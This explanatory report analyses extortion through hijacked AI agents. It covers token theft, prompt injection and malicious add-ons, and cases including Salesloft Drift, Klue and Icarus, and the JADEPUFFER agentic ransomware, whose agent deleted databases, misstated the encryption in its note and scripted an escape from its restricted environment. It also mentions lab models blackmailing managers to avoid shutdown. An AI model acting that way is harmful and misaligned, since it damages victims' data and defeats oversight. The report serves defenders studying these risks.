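# Extortion through hijacked AI agents and the economics of paying

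## What extortion through an AI agent is

In extortion through an AI agent, an attacker gains control of an organization's agent, or of the digital keys it uses, and demands money in exchange for not using that access to do harm. An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that acts through software tools as well as producing answers. Companies let agents read mail, look up customers, change code and move money, and an attacker who gains the same access can do the same things.

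Two other subjects have similar names. The first is criminals' use of their own AI, for instance to write convincing phishing emails. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) treats this as a separate channel of risk from attacks on the agents a company runs. The second is blackmail by the model itself. In laboratory tests, language models have written blackmail threats against fictional managers who planned to shut them down, with no outside criminal involved.

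Extortion through software is older than AI agents. The first widely known ransomware, the AIDS Trojan of 1989, reached its victims on floppy disks, scrambled the names of their files and demanded $189, payable to a post-office box in Panama. Ransomware grew after 2013, when the program CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in Bitcoin. Victims with good backups could still refuse to pay and restore their files. In late 2019 a group known as Maze made backups insufficient by copying files before locking them and publishing the files of victims who refused. Other groups adopted the method, and some stopped locking files altogether. In 2023 the Cl0p group copied data from hundreds of organizations through a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and demanded money only for not publishing it.

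Encryption extortion demands payment to restore data or systems that the attacker has locked, while data-theft extortion demands payment for a promise not to publish or sell stolen data. In both, the attacker needs leverage, meaning a loss he can threaten and the victim believes payment would avoid. An agent's access is probably better suited to copying data than to locking it, because a customer-service agent, for example, reads thousands of records in an ordinary week but seldom has the rights to encrypt a server.

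### What an agent can reach

Larkfield is an invented company that sells furniture online. Its AI customer-service agent reads and answers customers' emails, looks up names, addresses and orders in the customer database, and can issue refunds of up to $200 through a payment service. It saves short notes about each customer in its memory and reads them the next time that customer gets in touch. A software vendor hosts the agent, and another firm supplies an add-on that books delivery slots.

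The mailbox, the database and the payment service accept an access token from the agent instead of a password. An access token is a digital key that lets one program act in another on a user's behalf. Many tokens follow a standard named OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains it with the example of a customer who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and the server gives the printing service a token for certain data and a certain time. Otherwise she would have to share her password, and the service could reach everything in her account until she changed it. The service may also receive a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens as the old ones expire.

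The common kind of token is a "bearer" token. A companion standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), defines this as a token that any party that holds it can use. The service does not check whether the holder is the program that first received the token, so a copy works as well as the original.

OAuth lets companies limit what an agent can access and for how long, but many do not use these limits. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five cyber agencies from other countries, gives the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. It also describes a company that gives its purchasing agent broad access to reduce friction and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. In a January 2026 survey presented in Baron's *Identity and Access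 Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require. This may be partly because of the work involved in restricting access. Some 43% said that setting up and maintaining authentication for one agent takes one to ten days, and Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions then become practical shortcuts.

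Agents also keep access after they no longer need it. A third of Baron's respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials changed, and 9% answered rarely or never. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers nearly 8,000 remote servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for these connections. About 30% used OAuth, and 29% relied on static tokens or keys, which typically work until somebody replaces them. Many others exposed their tools without a login, and one of these gave any visitor access to more than 5,000 internal customer records. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that found static credentials in 53% and OAuth in only 8.5%. The two studies cover different sets of servers, so the difference between their results does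 not show a trend.

The evidence that companies watch their agents poorly is weaker. In Baron's survey, 43% of organizations ran agents under shared accounts and 31% under a human employee's identity, which makes it hard to establish afterwards who did what. The headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release for the same survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), slightly overstates the result, because its 68% includes everyone who did not claim to tell the two apart "very clearly". The Alliance, an industry body, collected 228 responses online. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The responses are security staff's opinions of their own controls, and nobody audited the systems. However, the six agencies describe a way for intrusions to go unnoticed that does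 not depend on survey data. An intruder who acts under an agent's identity leaves log entries that look legitimate, and detection software tuned to normal behaviour may raise no alarm.

### Four ways in

The simplest way in is to steal the agent's token or key. Ganesan describes coding agents whose credentials sit on a developer's machine, where the model, any program it starts and any malware on the machine can read them. Once copied, the credentials work from any other computer. Whoever copies the token for Larkfield's customer database can query the database directly, without touching the agent, and the database will log the queries as the agent's. Leaked credentials can keep working for years. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them, retested credentials of all kinds that it had confirmed as working in 2022. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64%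 still worked in January 2026.

In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries them out with its own legitimate access, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a token. Older software had a similar fault, SQL injection, in which text from a web form ran as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent it by keeping commands and data apart, but that fix does not carry over to language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and that current defences try to add the distinction from outside. The NCSC prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a trusted program that an outsider tricks into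 using its powers on the outsider's behalf.

The agent's permissions can be quite ordinary. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that is allowed to read local files and send email so that it can circulate meeting reminders with summaries attached. An attacker who steers it can have it email him private files, using only steps it takes every day. At Larkfield the attacker would only have to write to customer service. Whether the message works depends on the agent and its defences, which experimenters have tested at length.

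Agent hijacking is the general term for making an organization's own agent follow an attacker's instructions. NIST, the US standards agency, uses it as another name for prompt injection through outside data, but an attacker can also hijack an agent by taking over the vendor or platform that runs it. Larkfield's vendor holds tokens for all its customers and controls the standing instructions each agent starts with. One break-in there can expose many companies, however careful they were, and the attacker can then demand payment from both the vendor and each customer.

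The remaining method is a malicious add-on. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents by Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), gives the example of a calculator plug-in that works normally until a certain phrase appears and then acts with the agent's full privileges. An attacker can publish such a tool under a name close to a genuine one, or compromise a genuine one after companies have installed it. The six agencies describe a case much like Larkfield's, in which a company connects a third-party scheduling component to its support agent without a proper review, and an attacker takes over the component. The agent continues to rely on permission checks made at start-up, and the attacker moves from there to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

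### Four threats, and what is left of them after revocation

Dehghantanha's survey sorts the aims of attackers who hijack AI agents into seven goals, including data theft, fraud, wasted computing and lasting backdoors, but it does not list ransom. Hijacking becomes extortion when the attacker offers to sell the victim relief from one of these harms. Suppose an attacker copies the tokens for Larkfield's mailbox, customer database and payment service on a Friday and sends a demand on Monday morning. By noon Larkfield has revoked the tokens, which means it has asked the servers that issued them to stop accepting them. What the attacker can still offer to sell after that depends on what the demand threatened.

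If he threatens to publish, revoking his access at noon does not end the threat, because he has had a weekend to copy names, addresses, orders and complaints. The threat lasts as long as publication would hurt, which for home addresses means years. If Larkfield pays, it gets only a promise it cannot check, and he can make a second demand over the same files, which is known as re-extortion. This threat is somewhat worse with agents than in ordinary data theft because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note, an agent system gathers user requests, internal documents and keys to other services in one place. If the stolen material includes a working key to another service, he can still use it after Monday's revocation.

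Suppose instead that the attacker threatens to lock or destroy systems. Larkfield's agent can edit customer records, so anyone holding its database token can overwrite or scramble them. Revoking the token stops further damage at once, but the threat lasts until Larkfield restores the records from a backup. Warning Larkfield beforehand would give it time to revoke the token, so an attacker would probably scramble the records first and send his demand afterwards. How much he can destroy depends on what the agent is allowed to change. Larkfield's agent allows far less damage than the IT support agent that Abaev and colleagues describe, which can reach system files and install drivers. Whoever controls that agent could leave computers unable to start.

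Revocation weakens the threat of continued misuse most. The attacker offers to stop sending messages in Larkfield's name, issuing refunds to himself, or running up its bill for AI models (known as LLMjacking). He can sell this only while his access works, which may be past noon. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) specifies that a revoked token stops working immediately, but allows for a delay while the change spreads between servers. It requires issuers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Some services also check a token's contents without contacting the issuer, so a stolen access token can keep working there until it expires. The sample token in Jones and Hardt lasts 3,600 seconds. At one $200 refund every ten seconds, an hour's delay would cost Larkfield $72,000. A static key works until somebody cancels it,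 which requires knowing that it exists. Only 29% of Baron's respondents were very confident that they could rapidly cut off a misbehaving agent.

This assumes that the attacker stole the tokens. If he used prompt injection, he never had a token, and his next malicious email will work like the last one once Larkfield gives the agent a new token. A compromised add-on also regains access through the new token. If he controls the vendor, he receives the new token himself, and Larkfield has to disconnect the vendor until its systems are clean. Revoking a token without finding out how the attacker got in may therefore stop him for only a few hours.

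The last threat is corruption of the agent's memory or outputs. Over the weekend the attacker could have used the mailbox to plant false notes through the agent, so that it sends some refunds to the wrong account or gives some customers wrong advice about assembling a bunk bed. He then offers to sell Larkfield a list of what he changed. Dehghantanha's survey classifies attacks by where the foothold persists. An injected prompt lasts for a session and a stolen credential as long as the token, but a poisoned memory lasts as long as the memory does, and a compromised add-on can persist through its update channel. Revoking the tokens fixes neither of the last two. Larkfield has to go back to a copy of the memory from before the intrusion, but it may not be able to date the intrusion from its logs. The attacker might also be bluffing and have changed nothing, which Larkfield would have trouble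 checking.

The attacker can charge more when the victim would lose more by starting again. Larkfield can wipe its agent's notes and lose very little, so it has no good reason to pay for a list. A hospital whose agent had been writing to patients' records for a month could not wipe them, and would have to check all the agent's entries by hand.

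## Cases of extortion with stolen agent and integration credentials

In three well-documented thefts between August 2025 and June 2026, attackers broke into a software vendor, took the tokens its product used to access customers' accounts, and used them to copy data. Larkfield would face the same risk through the vendor that hosts its agent. The attackers used the tokens directly from their own computers and did not have to mislead a language model in any of the three thefts. Where an AI agent was involved, it mattered mainly because its maker held so many tokens for it.

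### Salesloft's Drift agent, August to October 2025

Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, makes Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, the online service where they keep records of their own customers and deals, and some had also connected it to their email. Salesloft held the tokens for these connections.

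According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. Google's threat intelligence group investigated and found that the attackers used the tokens against Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google could not identify the attackers and labeled them UNC6395. It told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations (*Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI*, 2025), though the number that lost data could be lower.

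The attackers exported records in bulk and then searched them for more credentials. These included access keys for Amazon's cloud service and tokens for the cloud database Snowflake, according to *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025). Keys like these can end up in Salesforce when customers paste them into support requests. An attacker who finds one may get into the systems of a company that has never used Drift.

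Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that on 9 August the attackers also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email feature. The software company Elastic had not been notified that it was affected, but it checked because it used Drift. It found one exposed mailbox, while its Salesforce account was untouched.

Salesloft first notified customers on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the company wrote that it had "detected a security issue in the Drift application" and urged customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would revoke the old tokens. It did not mention that the tokens had been stolen, so customers who followed the advice would have stopped further theft but had no reason to check what the attackers had already copied. Google issued a public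 warning on 26 August. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens and removed Drift from Salesforce's app marketplace, and Google revoked the affected email tokens.

By 7 October, seven weeks after the last known theft, extortionists using ShinyHunters, a name data thieves have used for years, were demanding money over data from Salesforce customers. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesforce wrote to its customers that day that it "will not engage, negotiate with, or pay any extortion demand". Salesforce also stressed that the theft of Salesloft data did not come from a flaw in its own platform. But it could refuse only on its own behalf. Each customer had its own records at stake, and it is not publicly known whether any of them paid.

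It is also not certain that the people making the demand carried out the Drift thefts. Krebs on Security described the data as "allegedly" stolen by ShinyHunters, and Google's label for the thieves did not link them to a named group. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026), however, discusses the Drift thefts under the ShinyHunters heading, together with a similar campaign in November 2025 through applications made by Gainsight, another Salesforce partner. Who carried out the thefts matters to victims because a group that never had the data can still send a convincing demand once the theft is in the news.

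By February 2026, the pressure on victims could go beyond publishing their files. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes advice from the security firm Unit 221B on SLSH, a group that combines the ShinyHunters name with those of two other gangs. Unit 221B warned that prolonged negotiation gives SLSH an incentive to increase the harm, possibly endangering employees and their families, and that "the breached data will never go back to the way it was." The firm is one of the group's targets, so it is not neutral, but the leverage it describes does not depend on stolen tokens.

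### Context.ai and Vercel, February to April 2026

Attackers stole the tokens of Salesloft's customers from Salesloft's own systems. At Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies, the weak point was Context.ai's AI Office Suite, a tool that an employee had connected to their work Google Workspace account. The connection gave Context.ai a token for that account.

The attack began with malware at Context.ai in February 2026. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* reports that the cybercrime intelligence firm Hudson Rock traced the malware to a Context.ai employee with sensitive access. The attacker then took OAuth tokens from Context.ai. A timeline by the security company Trend Micro marks each later step as confirmed, reported or unverified. It treats the companies' own statements as confirming that the attacker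 used a stolen token in March to enter the Vercel employee's account, and in March and April moved from there into Vercel's internal systems and began listing customers' environment variables.

Environment variables are settings that an application reads when it starts, and they often include passwords and keys for other services. According to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* (2026), Vercel reported that the attacker had exposed variables classed as non-sensitive. As of 24 April, it had no evidence of access to the sensitive ones or of tampering with the code packages it publishes. "Non-sensitive" described how a customer had stored a variable, not necessarily what was in it, so customers who had stored a working key that way had to replace it.

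Vercel published its bulletin on 19 April, at least nineteen days after the attacker first used the token, and its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, named Context.ai the same day. There may have been an earlier sign of trouble, as one Vercel customer wrote on X that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April. Trend Micro has only that source for the warning, though, and the key could have leaked in another way.

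Vercel said the incident affected a limited subset of customers but gave no total. Its investigators later found a small number of additional compromised accounts, as well as some customer accounts that intruders had entered by other means, apparently unrelated to the April incident. Vercel thought the compromise of Context.ai's application could extend to "its hundreds of users across many organizations".

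Much less is certain about the attempted sale than about the break-in. Shortly after the disclosure, somebody claiming to belong to ShinyHunters offered Vercel's data for $2 million on BreachForums, a marketplace for stolen data. BeyondMachines' *Vercel discloses internal system breach following third-party OAuth compromise* (2026) adds that the seller posted screenshots of internal dashboards and a file of employee records as proof. Trend Micro describes the seller's claims as unverified. The screenshots suggest that the seller had some of Vercel's data, possibly obtained from somebody else, but they don't establish who the seller was or how much more data there was to sell.

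The post offered the data for sale to anyone, including Vercel, for $2 million, though reports often call this a ransom demand. Such an offer can still put pressure on the victim, because someone else might buy the data. The $2 million is only what the seller hoped to get, and nothing made public so far shows that Vercel or any other buyer paid.

### Klue and Icarus, June 2026

Klue, a Vancouver company, collects information about its customers' competitors, and its Battlecards product delivers this to sales staff inside the programs they already use. Klue markets itself as an AI company, but the attackers broke into the ordinary software integration that moves data between Klue and other companies' software, not into an AI agent. The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, lists nine connected products, including Salesforce, Google Drive and Slack.

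The case is still a close analogue because Klue, like the maker of an agent, held a standing token for each customer that gives access to business records without a login. If Battlecards had been an AI agent, the theft could have gone the same way. The comparison is weaker for harms that depend on what an agent can do, such as sending refunds or writing to its memory, because the attackers only copied data.

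In its early statements, Klue traced the break-in to a credential created in 2022 for a limited pilot with a third party. Klue abandoned the integration but never revoked the credential, and could not establish whose it was or why it was still active. Klue's later *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), based on an investigation that the security company CrowdStrike finished on 30 June, identifies the credential as a personal access token for GitHub, where Klue keeps its code. CrowdStrike could not determine how the attacker obtained the token. The two descriptions probably refer to the same credential, although the summary does not mention the pilot.

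On 11 June the attacker used the GitHub token to add code to Klue's integration service, and this code collected the access and refresh tokens of Klue's customers. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and alerted Klue on 12 June. Klue shut down the affected systems that morning and replaced the stolen credentials, but the attacker's scripts had already been pulling records from customers' Salesforce accounts. ReliaQuest, a security company that found the theft independently while monitoring its clients' systems, saw it go on for about 24 hours.

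Customers learned what had happened more slowly. Klue sent a general alert on 13 June without saying who was affected. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, confirmed on 17 June that the attacker had reached its Salesforce data, and considered itself an incidental victim. Salesforce disabled the Klue app for all customers the same day. Its *Security Advisory* (2026) attributed the problem to the app's connection, not to the Salesforce platform. Klue made its first public statement on 19 June. By then, according to Millward's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (2026), outside companies had published reports of the breach.

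The attackers had started asking for money before that. Huntress (2026), a security company and Klue customer, published the messages its staff received on 16 June. The subject line was "top secret email", and the text gave the company 48 hours to make contact through Session, an encrypted messaging service. The sender, calling themselves "mr bean", wrote again 38 minutes later with a different contact address, explaining "wrong session lol". The messages came through an Australian homeware retailer's own mail servers, which the attackers had apparently also compromised. Huntress matched the contact address to the leak site of Icarus, an extortion group that says it has been active since 28 April 2026.

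On 19 June Icarus added Klue to the leak site and asked it to make contact "for a swift resolution", so that the companies Klue worked with would not suffer. If Klue refused, those companies could approach Icarus themselves, but would have to prove their identity by quoting a value from their own Salesforce records. Icarus implied that one payment by Klue would settle the matter for everybody. It did not name a sum in the post or in the emails that Huntress describes.

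Three days later Icarus published files from Huntress and several other companies. Huntress downloaded its own files and found business contacts, price quotes, subscription details and sales notes, but no passwords or payment card data. Some file names looked alarming, including one that referred to the payment company Stripe, but that file held only a few dates and similar details because Huntress had installed the Stripe connection and never used it. Huntress concluded that Icarus had exported everything it could reach, regardless of value. The company has an interest in calling the data harmless, but by then anybody could have checked the files.

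### Who paid Icarus, and who had the data afterwards

Within days the Icarus site went offline. On 25 June Klue told its customers privately that it was in contact with the group, that Icarus had reported taking steps to delete the data, and that there were "indications" this was true. Klue also said that, according to Icarus, a second group had obtained some of the data by exploiting a mistake the Icarus operator had made. This group had its own website, listed 195 Klue customers as victims, and threatened to publish everything unless they paid. The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* summarizes Klue's message to customers, which the news site TechCrunch had obtained.

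The claim that Klue paid comes from the second group. In the version Cyber Daily quotes, the group says the money went to a teenage member of Icarus based in or near Britain. TechCrunch could not verify this, and Klue did not respond when asked. SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked* treats the disappearance of the leak site as a sign that Klue might have paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), from a firm that handles extortion cases for victims, says only that a payment was "purportedly" made. Nobody has published an amount.

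A payment seems more likely than not. Icarus published several companies' files on 22 June, and a few days later it told Klue it was deleting the rest, which is hard to explain unless it got something in return. But an operator who had just been hacked might have taken the site down to protect himself. The only evidence of the deletion is Icarus's own claim and indications that Klue did not describe publicly.

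The figure of 195 also comes from the attackers. SecurityWeek counted roughly two dozen companies that had told their customers they were affected, about one in eight of the number claimed. The true number is probably in between. Klue has hundreds of customers, some of whom don't connect it to Salesforce, and a company that lost only sales contacts may see little reason to announce it.

It is unclear how much data the second group had. Icarus told Klue that the group had only samples for some customers, while the group threatened to "leak everything". Coveware gave an account closer to Icarus's, in which the group had victims' names and samples of the data. Klue suggested that customers ask the group for a random sample as proof, which is sensible because someone with only a few files could otherwise claim to have the full set.

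The two groups may have been the same people. McCabe and Feminella (2026), in *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft*, reported for ReliaQuest that on 21 June a Telegram account using the ShinyHunters name claimed the Klue breach but gave a contact address that belonged to Icarus. Martin, in *Salesforce OAuth Attacks Are Getting Worse*, raises the possibility that one set of people was posing as several to increase the pressure. In that case the second demand was re-extortion by the original thieves. If the groups were separate, Icarus had sold a promise it could no longer keep, because somebody else already had copies.

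Icarus also asked Klue to tell its customers not to pay the rival. Icarus had a commercial reason to do so, because extortionists who sell deletion need future victims to believe that it works, and each payment to a rival holding the same files would be evidence that it doesn't. Deletion promises are generally unreliable, and Klue's customers also had little influence over the deal. They faced a new demand over data that Klue may already have paid to protect.

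### What a token adds to a stolen password

An earlier campaign relied on stolen passwords rather than tokens. In 2024 criminals bought or found stolen logins for Snowflake customer accounts, many of which required only a username and password. *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (Krebs, 2024) describes how they used the logins to get into the accounts of some of the world's largest companies, and cites a *Wired* report that AT&T paid $370,000 to have stolen phone records deleted. A Canadian man pleaded guilty in August 2026. According to KIRO 7's *‘Hiding behind a screen’* (2026), the campaign reached more than 165 organizations and brought in over $2.5 million in ransom.

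The Snowflake thieves relied on accounts without a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. A stolen token bypasses that step because it stands for a login that has already taken place. The thieves also needed a separate login for each company, while Salesloft and Klue each held tokens for many companies.

Stolen tokens are also harder to notice in use. Microsoft found that the thefts through Drift and Gainsight often looked like the integrations' normal traffic and did not trigger the usual alerts about strange logins. Copying large amounts of data can still expose an attacker. Salesforce detected the Klue theft within about a day, perhaps because the two earlier campaigns had taught it what to look for. At Vercel, where the attacker entered through one employee's account rather than hundreds of customers' databases, at least nineteen days passed before public disclosure.

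A stolen token gives access only to the data the integration was allowed to see. The Snowflake passwords gave access to whole stores of data, including call and text records for roughly 110 million AT&T customers, while Klue's tokens mostly gave access to the names and work addresses of business contacts. The kind of data stolen probably matters more to an extortionist than the number of companies he reaches. If the Snowflake total includes AT&T's payment, AT&T paid about 15% of the money, and the average over all 165 organizations was only about $15,000. Drift may have given attackers access to four times as many organizations, but no ransom from it is publicly known.

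### What was still worth paying for

Klue cut off access in about a day, compared with twelve days for Salesloft, but a day was enough for Icarus to copy the data it later used in its demands. The attacker might not have got in if Klue had cancelled the 2022 credential when it dropped the pilot. Once the attackers had copies, the threats they could still make depended on the kind of data.

Vercel's customers were in the best position because a stolen key is useless once its owner replaces it. A customer who replaced every exposed variable removed most of what the thief could threaten with or sell. The stolen employee records could not be replaced. Drift's customers had lost both keys and personal data. They could cancel any Amazon or Snowflake keys in their support records if they found them before the attackers did, but they could not cancel the names and messages stored beside them. For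 most of Klue's customers, the remaining threat was the publication of sales contacts and prices, which is embarrassing and useful to fraudsters but seldom ruinous. Paying would have been a poor bargain for them, particularly with a second group claiming to have copies. Only 15% of Coveware's clients who faced data theft alone paid in the second quarter of 2026.

Klue had more to lose than any single customer. Salesforce and Gong, a service that records sales calls, had disabled its integration, and its chief executive was publicly acknowledging that "a single compromise can ripple across many organizations" (Nichols, 2026, *Klue hack leads to customer data breach*). Its customers included several security companies, which were publishing their own accounts of its failure. Salesforce, by contrast, could refuse to pay in October 2025 while pointing out that the flaw was not in its platform.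 Because a breach may drive away a vendor's customers, an attacker who steals an agent vendor's tokens has good reason to approach the vendor first.

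## Cases of ransom attacks on agent platforms and AI models

The thieves who took tokens from Salesloft and Klue copied data and left their victims' systems running. In June 2026 an attacker who broke in through software for building agents also encrypted and deleted a company's databases and left a ransom note. Within weeks the same attacker came back with a program to lock AI models. Criminals have also stolen from agents on people's own computers, but nobody has reported a ransom demand after those thefts.

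### JADEPUFFER, June 2026

Langflow is a free program that developers use to build agents and other applications on top of language models. Versions before 1.3.0 have a flaw that lets anyone who can reach the server over the internet run code on it without logging in. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw in May 2025 as one that attackers were using, but some owners had not updated a year later.

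*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that exploited this flaw. The cloud security company Sysdig recorded the attack, named the attacker JADEPUFFER, and considers the case the first documented "agentic ransomware" because an AI agent did the technical work. The agent was the attacker's own, but the attack began on the kind of server that companies build their agents on, and the agent took what such servers hold.

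It searched the Langflow server for keys to AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and for cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. It also copied the credentials and user records in Langflow's own database. Clark thinks Langflow servers attract attackers because people often set them up quickly, without network controls, and leave keys on them. An attacker can use the AI providers' keys for LLMjacking without contacting the victim. If he also uses them to run his attacking agent, the attack costs him almost nothing.

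The main target was a separate production server with a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for a company's other applications. The agent already had an administrator's password for the database and used it to create its own administrator account in Nacos. When the first login failed, it found the mistake and sent a correction 31 seconds later. It then encrypted all 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals and their history. It left a demand, a Bitcoin address and an email address in a new table named README_RANSOM, then deleted whole databases.

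Paying the ransom would almost certainly have been useless. The agent's code generated a random encryption key and printed it once, and Clark found that it never stored the key or sent it anywhere. However, the agent corrected its own errors, so it must have been reading the output of its commands, and the key could have survived in its logs if the attacker kept them and thought to look. Even then, the key would have unlocked only the configuration records. The agent wrote in its ransom note that it had also encrypted customer data, but the code that Clark reproduces encrypts only the configuration records, and the other databases were deleted. A comment in the agent's code described the deleted data as already backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

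The money might not have reached the attacker either. The Bitcoin address in the note is an example used throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a language model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions, and somebody moves each deposit out immediately. Clark could not tell whether the agent made up the payment details or the attacker controls the address. The deposits are therefore not evidence that this victim or any other paid JADEPUFFER.

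A victim who had read only the note would not have known this, so the attacker had some leverage even though he probably had nothing to sell. Anyone who receives a similar note now can look up Sysdig's report and is less likely to pay.

### What the human operator did

A few days after the report came out, Clark corrected some news coverage that had described the attack as running without any human oversight. In an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The database password had not come from the victim's Langflow server, which suggested that someone had obtained it in an earlier break-in. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* notes that none of this contradicts Sysdig's original claim, which concerned the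 technical execution.

CyberScoop reported that the attacker had used several models, and mentioned the stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. Clark later explained that those keys were loot and did not indicate which model had run the attack. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that Sysdig could not identify that model.

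The person behind JADEPUFFER seems to have been a beginner. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), published for the security company Expel, the company's analyst Aaron Walton points to the lost key and the lack of the operator's own Bitcoin address. An experienced extortionist would want victims to get their data back, since the next victim is more likely to pay if the last one recovered theirs. An amateur using an agent can do just as much damage without being able to undo it.

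Clark expects more attacks like this because they cost so little to run. Geoff McDonald, a researcher at Microsoft, has gone further and suggested that an attacker's budget is now the main limit, so thousands of campaigns could run at once. This is hard to reconcile with Clark's account of the human's part. If somebody still has to choose each victim and find a working database password, the attacker's time is also a limit. The agent saved labour in the middle of the attack by issuing more than 600 commands and scripts that a person would otherwise have had to write or adapt.

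It is also unclear how much harm JADEPUFFER caused. The Langflow server may have been a decoy that Sysdig ran to watch attackers. Clark does not call it one, but mentions text planted for intruders to read and a stolen file that the agent saved "inside the jail". The flaw was also still open when JADEPUFFER returned in July. If the server was a decoy, the keys on it were probably bait. Clark treats the production database as belonging to a real victim, but Sysdig has not named the owner, and nobody has said whether the owner answered the note. As of early July, Sysdig knew of no other victims.

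### ENCFORGE, July 2026

In the June attack, the agent improvised its encryption with the database's own functions. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that JADEPUFFER then returned to the same Langflow server with ENCFORGE, a finished ransomware program. The ransom note gave the same email address as in June. An imitator could have copied the address from Sysdig's first report, but victims would then have contacted someone else, so the operator was probably the same.

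ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types. Many are ordinary office and software files, but the list also covers nearly every common format for saved AI models, as well as training data and the search indexes that agents use to find relevant passages in a company's documents. The program's help text explains how to add more types, using model files as examples. Clark takes this as a sign that the author had AI systems in mind from the start.

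The new program also corrects the mistake that had made the June ransom worthless. Each run creates an encryption key and locks it with a second key built into the program. Only someone with the matching private key can unlock it, so the operator can restore files after payment if he has kept the private key and chooses to use it. According to the note, each victim has a different key, which would prevent one paying victim from helping the others. The note sets a seven-day deadline, after which the operator will supposedly delete the key. It includes no price, and victims must write for instructions.

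JADEPUFFER did not also steal data. ENCFORGE cannot send files out, and Sysdig saw no stolen data and no site for publishing it. The operator's only leverage is the loss of the files, so an owner with a recent backup that the program cannot reach has little reason to pay.

Clark estimates that rebuilding one fine-tuned model (an existing model that a company has trained further on its own data) would cost $75,000 to $500,000. This covers rented computing for several training runs and the time of the engineers who manage them. Clark says that final training runs are fairly cheap and that most of the cost comes from the experiments and labour needed to get a good result.

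Companies often keep several models on shared storage, where one run of ENCFORGE would lock all of them. On Clark's figures, replacing four models would cost between $300,000 and $2 million, though it might cost less in practice because the same engineers and data would serve for all four. If the training data was on the same machine, the company would have to collect it again before it could start retraining. The estimate also leaves out business lost in the meantime.

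For most owners, though, the loss would probably be smaller than the estimate. Clark writes that encrypted models cannot be restored, but that an owner with a backup loses only the work done since the last copy. Sysdig sells protection against this kind of attack and has not published the calculation behind its figures. The range is best read as the cost to a company that kept no copies, and no one has asked for it as a ransom.

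ENCFORGE would pose little direct threat to Larkfield, which rents its agent and owns no model. If Larkfield keeps a search index of its assembly instructions, it can rebuild the index from the instructions. The agent's vendor could be in more trouble if it had fine-tuned a model on years of customer emails. Its customers' agents might stop working until it paid the ransom or retrained the model, and their complaints would add to the pressure to pay.

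No victim of ENCFORGE has come forward. In the attack that Sysdig watched, the agent failed to download the program, then wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes to escape its restricted environment and run the program on the underlying machine. The last script could start the encryption and count the locked files, but Clark does not report that it locked anyone's models. Labels in the scripts suggest that the operator was tracking several targets. ENCFORGE is good evidence that at least one extortionist thinks companies would pay to get their models back, but there is no evidence yet that any company has paid.

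### Agents on people's own computers

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. It runs on its user's computer, where it can open files, log in to email and messaging accounts and use online services. Users can extend it by installing add-ons, called skills, from a marketplace named ClawHub.

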